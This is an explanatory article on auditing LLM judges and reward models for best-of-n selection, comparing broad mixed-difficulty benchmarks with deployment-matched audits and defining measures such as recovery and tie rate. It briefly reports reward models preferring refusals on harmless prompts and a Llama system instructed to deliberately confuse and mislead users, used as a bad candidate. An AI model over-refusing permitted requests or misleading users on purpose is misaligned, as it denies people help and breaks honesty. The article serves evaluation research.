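# Building evaluation sets for LLM judges that are as hard as the selections the judges make in use

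## What it means to audit an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares a model's answers. Developers turned to such judges because expert readers are expensive and sometimes inconsistent, and because older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that these metrics therefore miss much of what matters in a story or a set of instructions.

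Auditing an LLM judge means comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy ones on a set of examples before relying on it. Judges are often used to pick the best of several answers to the same request, and an audit on easy examples may be a poor measure of how well a judge will do that.

### Judges and reward models

A judge needs no special training and is often a general-purpose model given written instructions and the material to assess. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the input typically contains the user's request (the prompt), one or more candidate answers, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The model is told to act as an impartial judge of two answers, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard the answers'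 length and order. The judge then writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

A reward model does similar work by different means. It is a model that developers train on preference data to give an answer a numerical score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as a function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number, such that for a fixed prompt a higher number means a preferable answer. The training data usually consist of pairs of answers to one prompt, in which a person or an automatic check has marked one answer as better. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

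$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, as Lambert notes, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so this objective does not settle how scores for different prompts compare. A reward of 3.1 for a poem and 2.4 for tax advice does not necessarily mean that the poem is the better answer of its kind.

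A user can change an LLM judge's criteria by rewriting its instructions, whereas a reward model gets its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation. Either can be used to pick one answer out of several, so an audit of that use can treat them alike.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang et al., 2024) represents a judgment as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidates it sees together, and $R$ is the result. In pointwise judging, $n = 1$ and the judge typically gives the answer a score on a scale such as 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, $n = 2$ and the judge names the better answer. In listwise judging, $n \geq 3$ and the judge ranks the answers or selects the best.

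A pointwise judge produces a tie when it gives two answers the same score, which is likely on a coarse scale. Pairwise judges can declare a tie only if their instructions allow it. Gu and colleagues describe versions with two options (no ties), three options (including a tie), and four options (with separate ties for "both good" and "both bad"). Many users also run a pairwise judge twice, swapping the positions of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

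The formats also differ in how many judge calls they need. For eight candidates, pointwise judging takes eight calls and listwise judging can take one. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 with both orders. A sorting procedure could skip many of these comparisons if preferences were always consistent, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

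### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection means drawing $n$ answers to a prompt and keeping the one that the judge rates highest. With a pointwise judge or a reward model it runs as follows:

1. A model generates $n$ answers to the prompt, each independently of the others. These form the candidate pool.
2. The judge scores every candidate.
3. The system keeps the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest.
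4. If several candidates share the highest score, the system picks one of them at random.

A pairwise judge needs a different second and third step. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the winner with the next candidate until none remain. This takes $n - 1$ comparisons. Alternatively, the judge can compare all pairs, and each candidate's number of wins is then a score that the formulas below can use.

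The user receives only the selected answer, and the model that wrote it stays unchanged. Lambert reports that "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques. No judge can pick an answer better than the best one in the pool, and if all $n$ answers are equally good, the choice does not matter. A pool can come from sampling a single model repeatedly (a same-model pool) or from several models (a mixed-model pool).

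### Three uses that call for different checks

Besides picking single answers, judges are used for system ranking, which orders whole models by their average quality over many prompts. A judge can misjudge many individual answers and still rank the models correctly, provided that its errors do not favour one model over another, because they largely cancel in the average. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a judge's agreement with people about single answers from its agreement with them about the order of systems.

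In best-of-n selection, errors have no such chance to cancel before they do harm, because each prompt leads to one choice and the user gets the result. Detecting that one prompt generally draws worse answers than another doesn't help the judge choose either, since it raises or lowers the scores of all the candidates for a prompt together.

Judges' scores are also used to train models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to each prompt and adjusts the model according to how each answer's score compares with the others in its group. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the group provides no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often such uniform groups occur, as well as the judge's accuracy. Auditing a judge is also harder for training than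 for selection with a fixed model, because the model changes as it learns and the judge soon has to score answers unlike those in any earlier audit.

### The audit set and its reference labels

An audit set consists of prompts, candidates for each prompt, and reference labels. A reference label, also called a "gold label" or "oracle", is the verdict against which an auditor checks the judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure with human raters in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Several people rate each item, and the evaluator merges their ratings into a single label, then treats high agreement between the judge and the labels as evidence that the judge is good. They warn that many items may have no single correct label.

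Labels can also come from programs or stronger models. For some tasks, a program can check correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, uses such checks for instructions like "Answer without the letter u". Where neither people nor programs are practical, auditors use stronger models. Zhang and colleagues take the majority vote of three. This kind of audit measures agreement with the stronger models, so its labels include their mistakes.

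### Five measures

Suppose an audit set has $m$ prompts with $n$ candidates each. Let $S_{xi}$ be the judge's score for candidate $i$ of prompt $x$, and let $O_{xi}$ be that candidate's reference label, a number where higher is better. Landesberg (2026) sets out the following measures in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

**Global correlation** is the ordinary correlation between scores and labels over all $m \times n$ answers:

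$$r = \frac{\sum_{x,i} (S_{xi} - \bar S)(O_{xi} - \bar O)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,i} (S_{xi} - \bar S)^2 \; \sum_{x,i} (O_{xi} - \bar O)^2}}$$

Here $\bar S$ and $\bar O$ are averages over the whole audit set. Differences between prompts affect this figure in the same way as differences between answers to one prompt, so it can mislead an auditor who cares about selection.

**Within-prompt correlation** removes the differences between prompts. It replaces the overall averages with the averages for each prompt, $\bar S_x$ and $\bar O_x$:

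$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{x,i} (S_{xi} - \bar S_x)(O_{xi} - \bar O_x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,i} (S_{xi} - \bar S_x)^2 \; \sum_{x,i} (O_{xi} - \bar O_x)^2}}$$

**Top-1 accuracy** is how often the judge picks the candidate with the best reference label. Let $T_x$ be the set of candidates that share the judge's highest score for prompt $x$, and $B_x$ the set that share the best label. With random tie-breaking, and counting any member of $B_x$ as a success,

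$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_x \frac{|T_x \cap B_x|}{|T_x|}$$

**Recovery** is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's picks achieve:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar O_{\text{judge}} - \bar O_{\text{random}}}{\bar O_{\text{best}} - \bar O_{\text{random}}}$$

The three terms are the average labels of the judge's picks, random picks and the best candidates, each taken over all prompts. Recovery is 100% for perfect selection, 0% for a judge that only matches chance, and negative for one that does worse. Because the averaging comes before the division, prompts with a larger gap between the best candidate and a random pick count more.

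**Tie rate** is the share of candidate pairs to which the judge gives equal scores:

$$\text{tie rate} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_x \frac{\#\{i < j : S_{xi} = S_{xj}\}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tie rate with eight answers, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are ties between answers that score 0.8, so the tie rate is 53.6%.

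### A pool of four candidates

Landesberg gives an example in which four candidates for one prompt have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection yields 0.90 and random choice yields 0.7425 on average, so a judge can add at most 0.1575. If the judge gives all four the same score and ties are broken at random, the expected quality is still 0.7425 and recovery is zero.

Other judges can face the same four candidates. The scores below are invented, and run from the best candidate to the worst.

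| Judge's scores | Expected quality | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery | Tie rate | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 5 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |
| 8, 6, 6, 6 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 8, 8, 6, 5 | 0.80 | 50% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0.7425 | 25% | 0% | 100% | undefined |
| 7, 8, 6, 5 | 0.70 | 0% | −27% | 0% | 0.33 |

The last judge makes one mistake, swapping the top two candidates, and does worse than a random draw. Its pick is worth 0.70, while a random draw has a one in four chance of picking the candidate worth 0.90. Its within-prompt correlation is still positive because it ranks the lower candidates correctly. The tie rate can also mislead. In the second row, half the pairs tie without reducing the gain, because all the ties are among losing candidates. In the third row, one tie at the top removes almost two-thirds of the gain.

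A judge can also have high recovery despite low top-1 accuracy. If the second candidate had a quality of 0.89 instead of 0.70, the last judge's top-1 accuracy would still be zero, but its recovery would be 91%. An auditor needs top-1 accuracy to know how often the judge finds the best answer, and recovery to know how much quality the user loses.

All these numbers depend on what the auditor puts into the set. In the pool above, the 0.90 candidate forms a widely separated pair with each of the other three, because their true quality differs a lot. Those three form close pairs with one another, such as 0.69 and 0.68, because their true quality differs little. An auditor could fill a set with either kind of pair, or build a mixed-difficulty set that combines close pairs with pairs in which one answer is plainly worse. A matched audit instead copies the prompts, candidates, pool size and judging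 method of the deployment, the setting in which the judge will work. The same judge can score quite differently on these sets, so the auditor has to decide which prompts, candidates and labels make an audit informative about the choices the judge will make in deployment.

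## The case for broad audits of mixed difficulty

One approach is to build a public evaluation set with prompts on many topics, answers from strong and weak models, and pairs of answers that range from close to far apart in quality. Developers then test their judges on this same set. Sharing a set is cheap and makes judges comparable. Another argument for this approach is that a judge's errors can cancel out in an average.

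### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The practice of validating LLM judges by their agreement with people comes largely from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models of very different strength, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Chatbot Arena was a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The researchers sampled 3,000 of the about 30,000 votes it gathered in its first month.

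On MT-Bench's opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties included and the changed verdicts counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 66% of the time and the raters agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM judge could stand in for human raters.

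The exclusions removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, probably the harder ones. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models' win rates, from about 70% when the rates were similar to nearly 100% when they differed most. The 85% is therefore an average over one particular mixture of pairs. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 98% of widely separated ones would score 84% on a set with equal numbers of each, but 73% on a set in which nine pairs out of ten are close.

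Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on very close pairs, made by drawing two answers to each question from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Even people could not tell some of these answers apart, but a judge that found no difference could have declared a tie both times.

### RewardBench and its saturation

A year later, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* to provide "a broad set of basic evaluations for reward models". Until then, researchers had mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of training data, where disagreement among the human raters capped accuracy at 60–70%. Several newer datasets had no test portion. Each *RewardBench* item has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one, with a checkable reason why the chosen answer is better, such as a bug in the other.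 The reward model scores each answer separately and passes if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing is right about half the time.

The designers varied the difficulty on purpose. The last column below gives the results of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading open model at the time.

| Section | Pairs | Typical comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | An answer rated 10 against one rated 1 | 96.9% |
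| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer rated 7–8 against one rated 5–6, or against a fluent answer to a slightly different question | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against code with a bug | 97.3% |

A fifth section, of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score. That score can hide large differences between sections. Starling-RM-34B scored 81.4% overall, but 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard, which is not far above guessing.

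Malik and colleagues call RewardBench the first and most widely used benchmark for reward models, but by May 2025 the best models scored above 95%, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) called it no longer relevant for judging them. One percentage point is about 30 of the 2,985 pairs in the four main sections, so a few faulty labels can decide the order of the leaders. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also points to such faults in Chat Hard, where GPT-4 supplied the labels for some prompts, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. RewardBench 2, the successor by Malik and colleagues, is much harder.

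Saturation is an argument for replacing a broad set regularly. It doesn't refute the idea of having one.

### What a shared set offers

If two teams test their judges on different data and report 82% and 88%, nobody can tell whether the second judge is better or its test is easier. A common test set removes that doubt, and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) credits RewardBench with making systematic comparison possible. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations in which one is unambiguously worse, and uses them to rank 21 judges in three subject areas. The order stayed stable with a different way of selecting pairs, a different rating method or only part of the data. The ranking is therefore reproducible, but the same order might not hold on close pairs.

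A shared set is also cheap to use, because someone has already paid for the labels, which are the expensive part. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) reused existing Chatbot Arena votes and collected about 60,000 verdicts from five LLM judges for roughly $157.

Broad audits help catch faults that a developer did not think to look for. On RewardBench's safety section, the reward model UltraRM-13b chose a refusal over a dangerous answer in only 18% of pairs, but on harmless prompts containing alarming words, it correctly chose the helpful answer 95% of the time. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite fault, choosing the refusal in 93% of the dangerous pairs but the helpful answer in only 42% of the harmless ones. A company that audited either model only on cooking questions would not find its fault until a user asked about something else.

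The last advantage is independence. A team that builds an audit from its own pipeline can carry over its blind spots, for instance by taking labels from the same model family as the judge. An outside set avoids this, but if it is public, developers can tune their models to it. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, suspect that some newer reward models slightly overfit RewardBench. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that optimizing for one benchmark may trigger Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) and lower results on other benchmarks. It recommends testing on several diverse benchmarks, which would make an audit broader.

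### Why averaging rescues a noisy judge

Suppose a judge scores answers from two models, A and B, to the same $m$ prompts. Its score for A's answer to prompt $x$ is

$$S_{xA} = O_{xA} + b_A + \varepsilon_{xA}$$

where $O_{xA}$ is the answer's true quality, $b_A$ is a constant bias for or against A, and $\varepsilon_{xA}$ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The same holds for B. If the random errors are independent, the difference between the two average scores is

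$$\bar S_A - \bar S_B = (\bar O_A - \bar O_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{sd(noise)} = \sigma\sqrt{2/m}$$

The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, $m$, so quadrupling the prompts halves it. The bias terms do not depend on $m$, so adding prompts does not reduce them.

As an invented example, suppose A's answer is better by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale on every prompt, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with $\sigma = 2$. The judge is then very noisy compared with the difference it has to detect.

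| Prompts | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of ranking A first, no bias | Chance of ranking A first, 0.5-point bias towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 54% | 47% |
| 25 | 0.57 | 70% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 86% | 24% |
| 500 | 0.13 | 99% | 6% |

With 500 prompts, the unbiased judge is almost certain to name the better model. If the same judge picks the better answer to each prompt, it is right about 271 times and wrong about 229 times, an accuracy of about 54%. Auditing the judge on more prompts measures that accuracy more precisely but doesn't raise it.

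Averaging the judge's repeated verdicts on the same answers also reduces error, but only error that varies from run to run. Han and Kim repeated about 500 comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every one. Yet its agreement with the human votes was only 0.30 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement comes from the voters, since each comparison had a single vote, but asking the judge again will not correct the verdicts it gets wrong.

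### Good rankings from weak judges

Several experiments support the averaging argument. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and asked a range of judges to mark each answer correct or incorrect. They measured agreement with human marking by Scott's pi, which also corrects for chance, on a scale up to 100. The small model Mistral 7B reached 66, and a simple program that looked for the reference answer in the response reached 64. Human raters reached 96 against their own majority verdict. Yet Mistral's ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98, and the program's at 0.99.

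Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a strict teacher, whose marks are too low for everyone but who still puts the class in the right order. The arithmetic is simple if each answer is either right or wrong. Let the judge pass a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with true accuracy $p$ then has a pass rate of

$$f + (t - f)\,p$$

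which rises with $p$ as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, models that are 70% and 60% accurate get pass rates of 65% and 60%. Both figures are off, but the order is correct.

Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges on answers from 63 systems to 500 prompts, counting each combination of a model and a way of asking it as one judge. The best judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, so it put about 92% of pairs of systems in the same order. Judges with higher scores on RewardBench did not always rank the systems better. They explain that a judge whose few errors all favour one system can produce a worse ranking than a judge with many errors spread evenly.

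*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* isolates this difference by using one set of human preferences to order a group of judges twice, first by their accuracy on single comparisons and then by how well they ranked systems when the same comparisons were averaged. The two orders differed substantially. Gao and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of comparisons, using more prompts was better than making more comparisons per prompt.

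The sharpest contrast between ranking and selection comes from mathematics, where the correct answer is rarely disputed. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two models' solutions to the same problem and asked whether both, one or neither was right. They counted which model's solutions each judge chose more often. Judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters favoured the better model in over 90% of model pairs, and the larger judges did so consistently.

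Stephan and colleagues gained little by using the judges' choices as final answers. Compared with using the better of the two models alone, accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 0.9 with Qwen 2.5 14B. Letting the judge solve the problem itself and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

The judges tended to prefer the stronger model's solution even when it was wrong. When only the weaker model was right, their accuracy often fell below 20%. This bias helps judges rank models but makes them worse at selecting individual answers. For example, a judge that always picks the answer of a model with 80% accuracy over that of a model with 60% ranks the two models correctly, but its picks are 80% accurate, the same as if the user had used the stronger model without a judge.

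### When the errors do not cancel

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a clear case of bias in how LLM judges evaluate search results. Human raters placed a set of reference rankings above all those produced by LLM-based systems, but LLM judges placed the reference rankings below them all. More queries would only have made the judges' wrong result look more certain, as in the last column of the table above.

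A judge can also misrank models without favouring any of them. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge that treats all models consistently will rank them correctly when there are two score levels, but may not when there are three or more. Suppose the true scores are 0, 1 and 2. Model A's answers are all worth 1, while 60% of model B's are worth 2 and the rest are worth 0, for an average of 1.2. A judge that scores the 0s and 2s correctly but gives half of the 1s a 2 will put A at 1.5 and B at 1.2, reversing their order even though it applies the same standard to both.

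Han and Kim tested how far the optimistic view holds for recent judges. Before collecting the main results, they preregistered a prediction that agreement on single comparisons would be low but that the judges' rankings would stay close to the human ranking, with a median tau above 0.8. Five judges then assessed 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Agreement was low, as predicted, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

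For the two best-aligned judges, 25 verdicts per pair were enough to reliably reproduce the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap. The worst-aligned judge, GPT-6 Luna, failed to do so on 16 of the 23 at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. It ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the failure, and a ranking of nine systems is coarse. Still, the results fit the formula, because collecting more verdicts reduced the error from noise but not the error from bias.

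Systems of similar quality are also harder to tell apart. Gao and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.96 with Chatbot Arena across 18 models, but performance dropped sharply, in one case by 25 points, when they kept only pairs of models with similar ratings. Developers comparing two versions of the same model face this harder problem, so a good correlation over a wide range of models should not reassure them much.

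### Where a broad audit fits

A broad audit suits a judge whose verdicts will be averaged, as in a leaderboard or a comparison between clearly different models. The audit should include many prompts and check the judge's ranking of systems directly, because accuracy on single answers doesn't reliably predict whether the ranking is correct. A few human labels for each system can reveal a bias that thousands more judge verdicts would not remove.

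A broad audit also suits a judge that will face mixed material. A developer may want to filter answers collected from many sources, some of them nonsense, or choose between a strong model and a much weaker one. A mixed-difficulty set resembles these jobs if its proportions are about right. If they are not, the auditor can report accuracy separately for close and widely separated pairs and weight the results by how often each kind occurs in use. The judge with 70% accuracy on close pairs and 98% on widely separated ones would have an expected accuracy of 92% in a job where one pair in five is close. If nearly all the pairs are close, as they may be when one good model writes every candidate, expected accuracy falls towards 70%, and the easy pairs in the audit contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

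## The case for matching the audit to deployment

A matched audit takes more work than running a judge on a public set, so the case for it depends on how much the two results differ. Landesberg (2026) measured this difference for best-of-n selection from pools of similar answers and found it large.

### Four similar answers to each of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg's main benchmark has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. The answers come from four systems that Landesberg and Narayan set up for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of system ranking. Two are the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the same instructions but different random seeds. The third is that model told to imagine parallel universes and give the answer that would most improve the user's life. The fourth is the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge, which Landesberg names as GPT-5, scored each answer separately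 on a coarse scale of about 20 values.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% (95% interval: 18.8–23.2%) |

The judge found the best answer less than a third of the time, though a developer who saw only the 0.47 might call it moderately good. A random draw would find the best answer 25% of the time if each prompt had only one. In a subsample of 500 prompts, two or more candidates tied for the highest score 99% of the time, so almost every choice was partly random. The judge mostly helped by ruling out weaker candidates.

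Landesberg also calculated how much quality would rise if the reference labels replaced the judge on some prompts. Those figures imply that a random pick scored about 76.0 out of 100, the judge's pick 77.8 and the best candidate 84.5. The judge therefore added 1.8 of a possible 8.5 points over a random pick.

### Why the global correlation is higher

A judge can also raise its global correlation by noticing which prompts draw better answers, but this doesn't help it select among answers to the same prompt. For example, almost all competent models can supply a synonym but will struggle with an obscure question about local history.

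A short derivation separates this effect from the ability to compare answers. Write each score and each label as the prompt's average plus the answer's deviation from that average:

$$S_{xi} = \bar S_x + s_{xi}, \qquad O_{xi} = \bar O_x + o_{xi}$$

The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so the products of averages and deviations cancel. What remains of the covariance is one part from the averages and one part from the deviations. Let $B_S$ and $B_O$ be the shares of the variance in scores and labels that lie between prompts, and let $r_{\text{between}}$ be the correlation between the prompts' average scores and average labels. Then

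$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_S B_O} \; + \; r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)}$$

In Landesberg's benchmark, 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels lies between prompts. The two square roots are therefore about 0.77 between prompts and 0.22 within them. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes only $0.27 \times 0.22 = 0.06$ to the global figure, and the other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts. Almost nine-tenths of the global correlation thus reflects agreement about which prompts draw good answers. This share depends on the material. Landesberg found a smaller gap between the two correlations on a set of mathematics problems, where only 30% of the label variance lay between prompts.

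The formula also shows why the global correlation does not determine recovery. The table below compares the real judge with two hypothetical ones, using the variance shares from Landesberg's benchmark for all three.

| Judge | Between-prompt correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Global correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares answers to one prompt at random | 0.61 | 0 | 0.47 | 0% |
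| Landesberg's judge | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Ranks the answers to every prompt perfectly | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 100% |

Landesberg proves the general version: any global correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

Suppose a judge reads only the prompt, predicts the prompt's average label perfectly, and gives all four candidates that score. Its global correlation would be $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90$, almost twice that of Landesberg's judge, but its recovery would be zero.

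Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks automatic metrics by their correlation with human judgments of translations. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics to expose flaws in this procedure. These metrics lack information that any sound metric needs. One sentinel is given the source text but not the translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports this sentinel's results under four ways of evaluating metrics. The sentinel ranks 25th under three of them, with a score of exactly zero under two. Under the fourth, it scores 0.262 and ranks 13th, ahead of metrics that are given the translation.

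The sentinel has evidently learned which texts are hard to translate. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that it predicted difficulty better than the other existing trained models. So a prompt alone can contain enough information to produce a respectable correlation.

WMT's organisers have used both kinds of correlation. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), for a long time they calculated a correlation among the translations of each source segment and averaged the results. In 2021 they switched to one correlation over all translations, and in 2022 they used both. The per-segment average differs slightly from the within-prompt correlation in the formula, which pools the deviations from all prompts, but both remove the effect of some texts being harder than others.

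Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges by isotonic regression, which fits them to the labels as closely as possible without reversing the order of any two. Global correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Rescaling can make a score a better estimate of an answer's quality, but it doesn't change which candidate scores highest, except by creating ties.

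Landesberg also tried a version that took answer length into account. This broke many ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

### Adding one bad candidate

Landesberg and Narayan had also set up a fifth system, Llama 3.3 70B instructed to be unhelpful and to deliberately confuse and mislead the user. Landesberg added its answers to the benchmark and recalculated the measures.

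| Candidates | Global correlation | Sign agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same four and the bad one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

Sign agreement is the share of pairs, excluding ties, that the judge puts in the same order as the labels. All three measures rose sharply, although the judge was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. Landesberg could raise the global correlation as high as 0.89 by varying the share of easy pairs.

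The rise in sign agreement is partly a matter of counting. Five candidates make ten pairs, of which four include the bad answer and six do not. The judge ties 67% of the six similar pairs, so only about two of them count. If it almost never ties the easy pairs, all four of those count. Easy pairs are then 40% of all pairs but two-thirds of the pairs that enter the calculation. The judge orders 98.2% of the easy pairs and 67.6% of the similar ones correctly, which gives

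$$\frac{4 \times 98.2\% + 2 \times 67.6\%}{6} \approx 88\%$$

This has a perverse consequence. The next table varies the tie rate among similar pairs and keeps everything else the same.

| Ties among similar pairs | Similar pairs that count | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 80% |
| 67% | 2.0 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 94% |

The more often the judge fails to choose between close answers, the better it looks.

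Recovery rises for a different reason. In the earlier pool of four candidates with quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that ties them all picks an answer worth 0.7425 on average and has zero recovery. Now add a fifth candidate with a quality of 0.10, and let the judge give it a lower score than the others. The judge still picks at random from the original four, so its pick is still worth 0.7425. A random draw from all five, however, is worth only 0.614:

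$$\text{recovery} = \frac{0.7425 - 0.614}{0.90 - 0.614} \approx 45\%$$

The user receives answers of the same quality as before. Recovery has risen from 0% to 45% only because the random-choice baseline has become worse. Top-1 accuracy is harder to inflate this way. It stays at 25% in this example, although the rate expected by chance falls from 25% to 20%.

The same unhelpful system also inflates the judge's accuracy at ranking systems. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the judge's raw scores ordered 90.9% of system pairs correctly, averaged over many runs. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system. If the judge always ordered those four correctly, it was right about 85% of the time on the other six.

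The higher figures suit some deployments. If a fifth of the candidates are this bad, perhaps because the model often misreads the request, a recovery of 67% is a fair forecast, and an audit of close pairs alone would underestimate recovery. Landesberg advises auditing on similar candidates because best-of-n selection usually involves them. Even when candidates vary this much in quality, a developer would want to know that most of the recovery comes from rejecting terrible answers, since a simple filter might do that with less compute than a judge.

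### Earlier warnings

Researchers evaluating automatic metrics for text ran into this problem before LLM judges existed. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) points out that the available human judgments of summaries were by-products of two older series of competitions, DUC and TAC, and that newer systems typically wrote better summaries than the best competitors of that time. Metrics that gave similar results on the old, average-quality summaries disagreed strongly about high-scoring ones. Without human judgments of high-scoring summaries, nobody could tell which metric to trust, so Peyrard called for collecting them.

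Answers of similar quality may be hard to rank even when none of them is good. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, revisited the earlier experiments and found that metrics disagree about summaries from any narrow range of scores, including a low one. They attribute this to summaries with similar scores being similar to each other and therefore hard to rank. If they are right, a sample of excellent answers is not necessarily a hard test, because the answers may still differ widely in quality.

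Peyrard and Bhandari's team compared metrics with one another, which shows that metrics disagree but not which ones are wrong. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) compared metrics with human judgments. They noted that researchers usually compare systems whose automatic scores differ only slightly, so they calculated the correlation only for such pairs. Their best estimate for ROUGE, one of the most widely used metrics, was near zero.

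Translation metrics show the same pattern. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports correlations of up to 0.9 with human judgments over many systems, but sometimes negative correlations over the best four. Outliers are part of the reason. If one system is far worse than the rest, nearly every metric ranks it last, and that alone can produce a high correlation even if the metric orders the other systems at random. Landesberg's unhelpful system has the same effect on an audit of individual answers.

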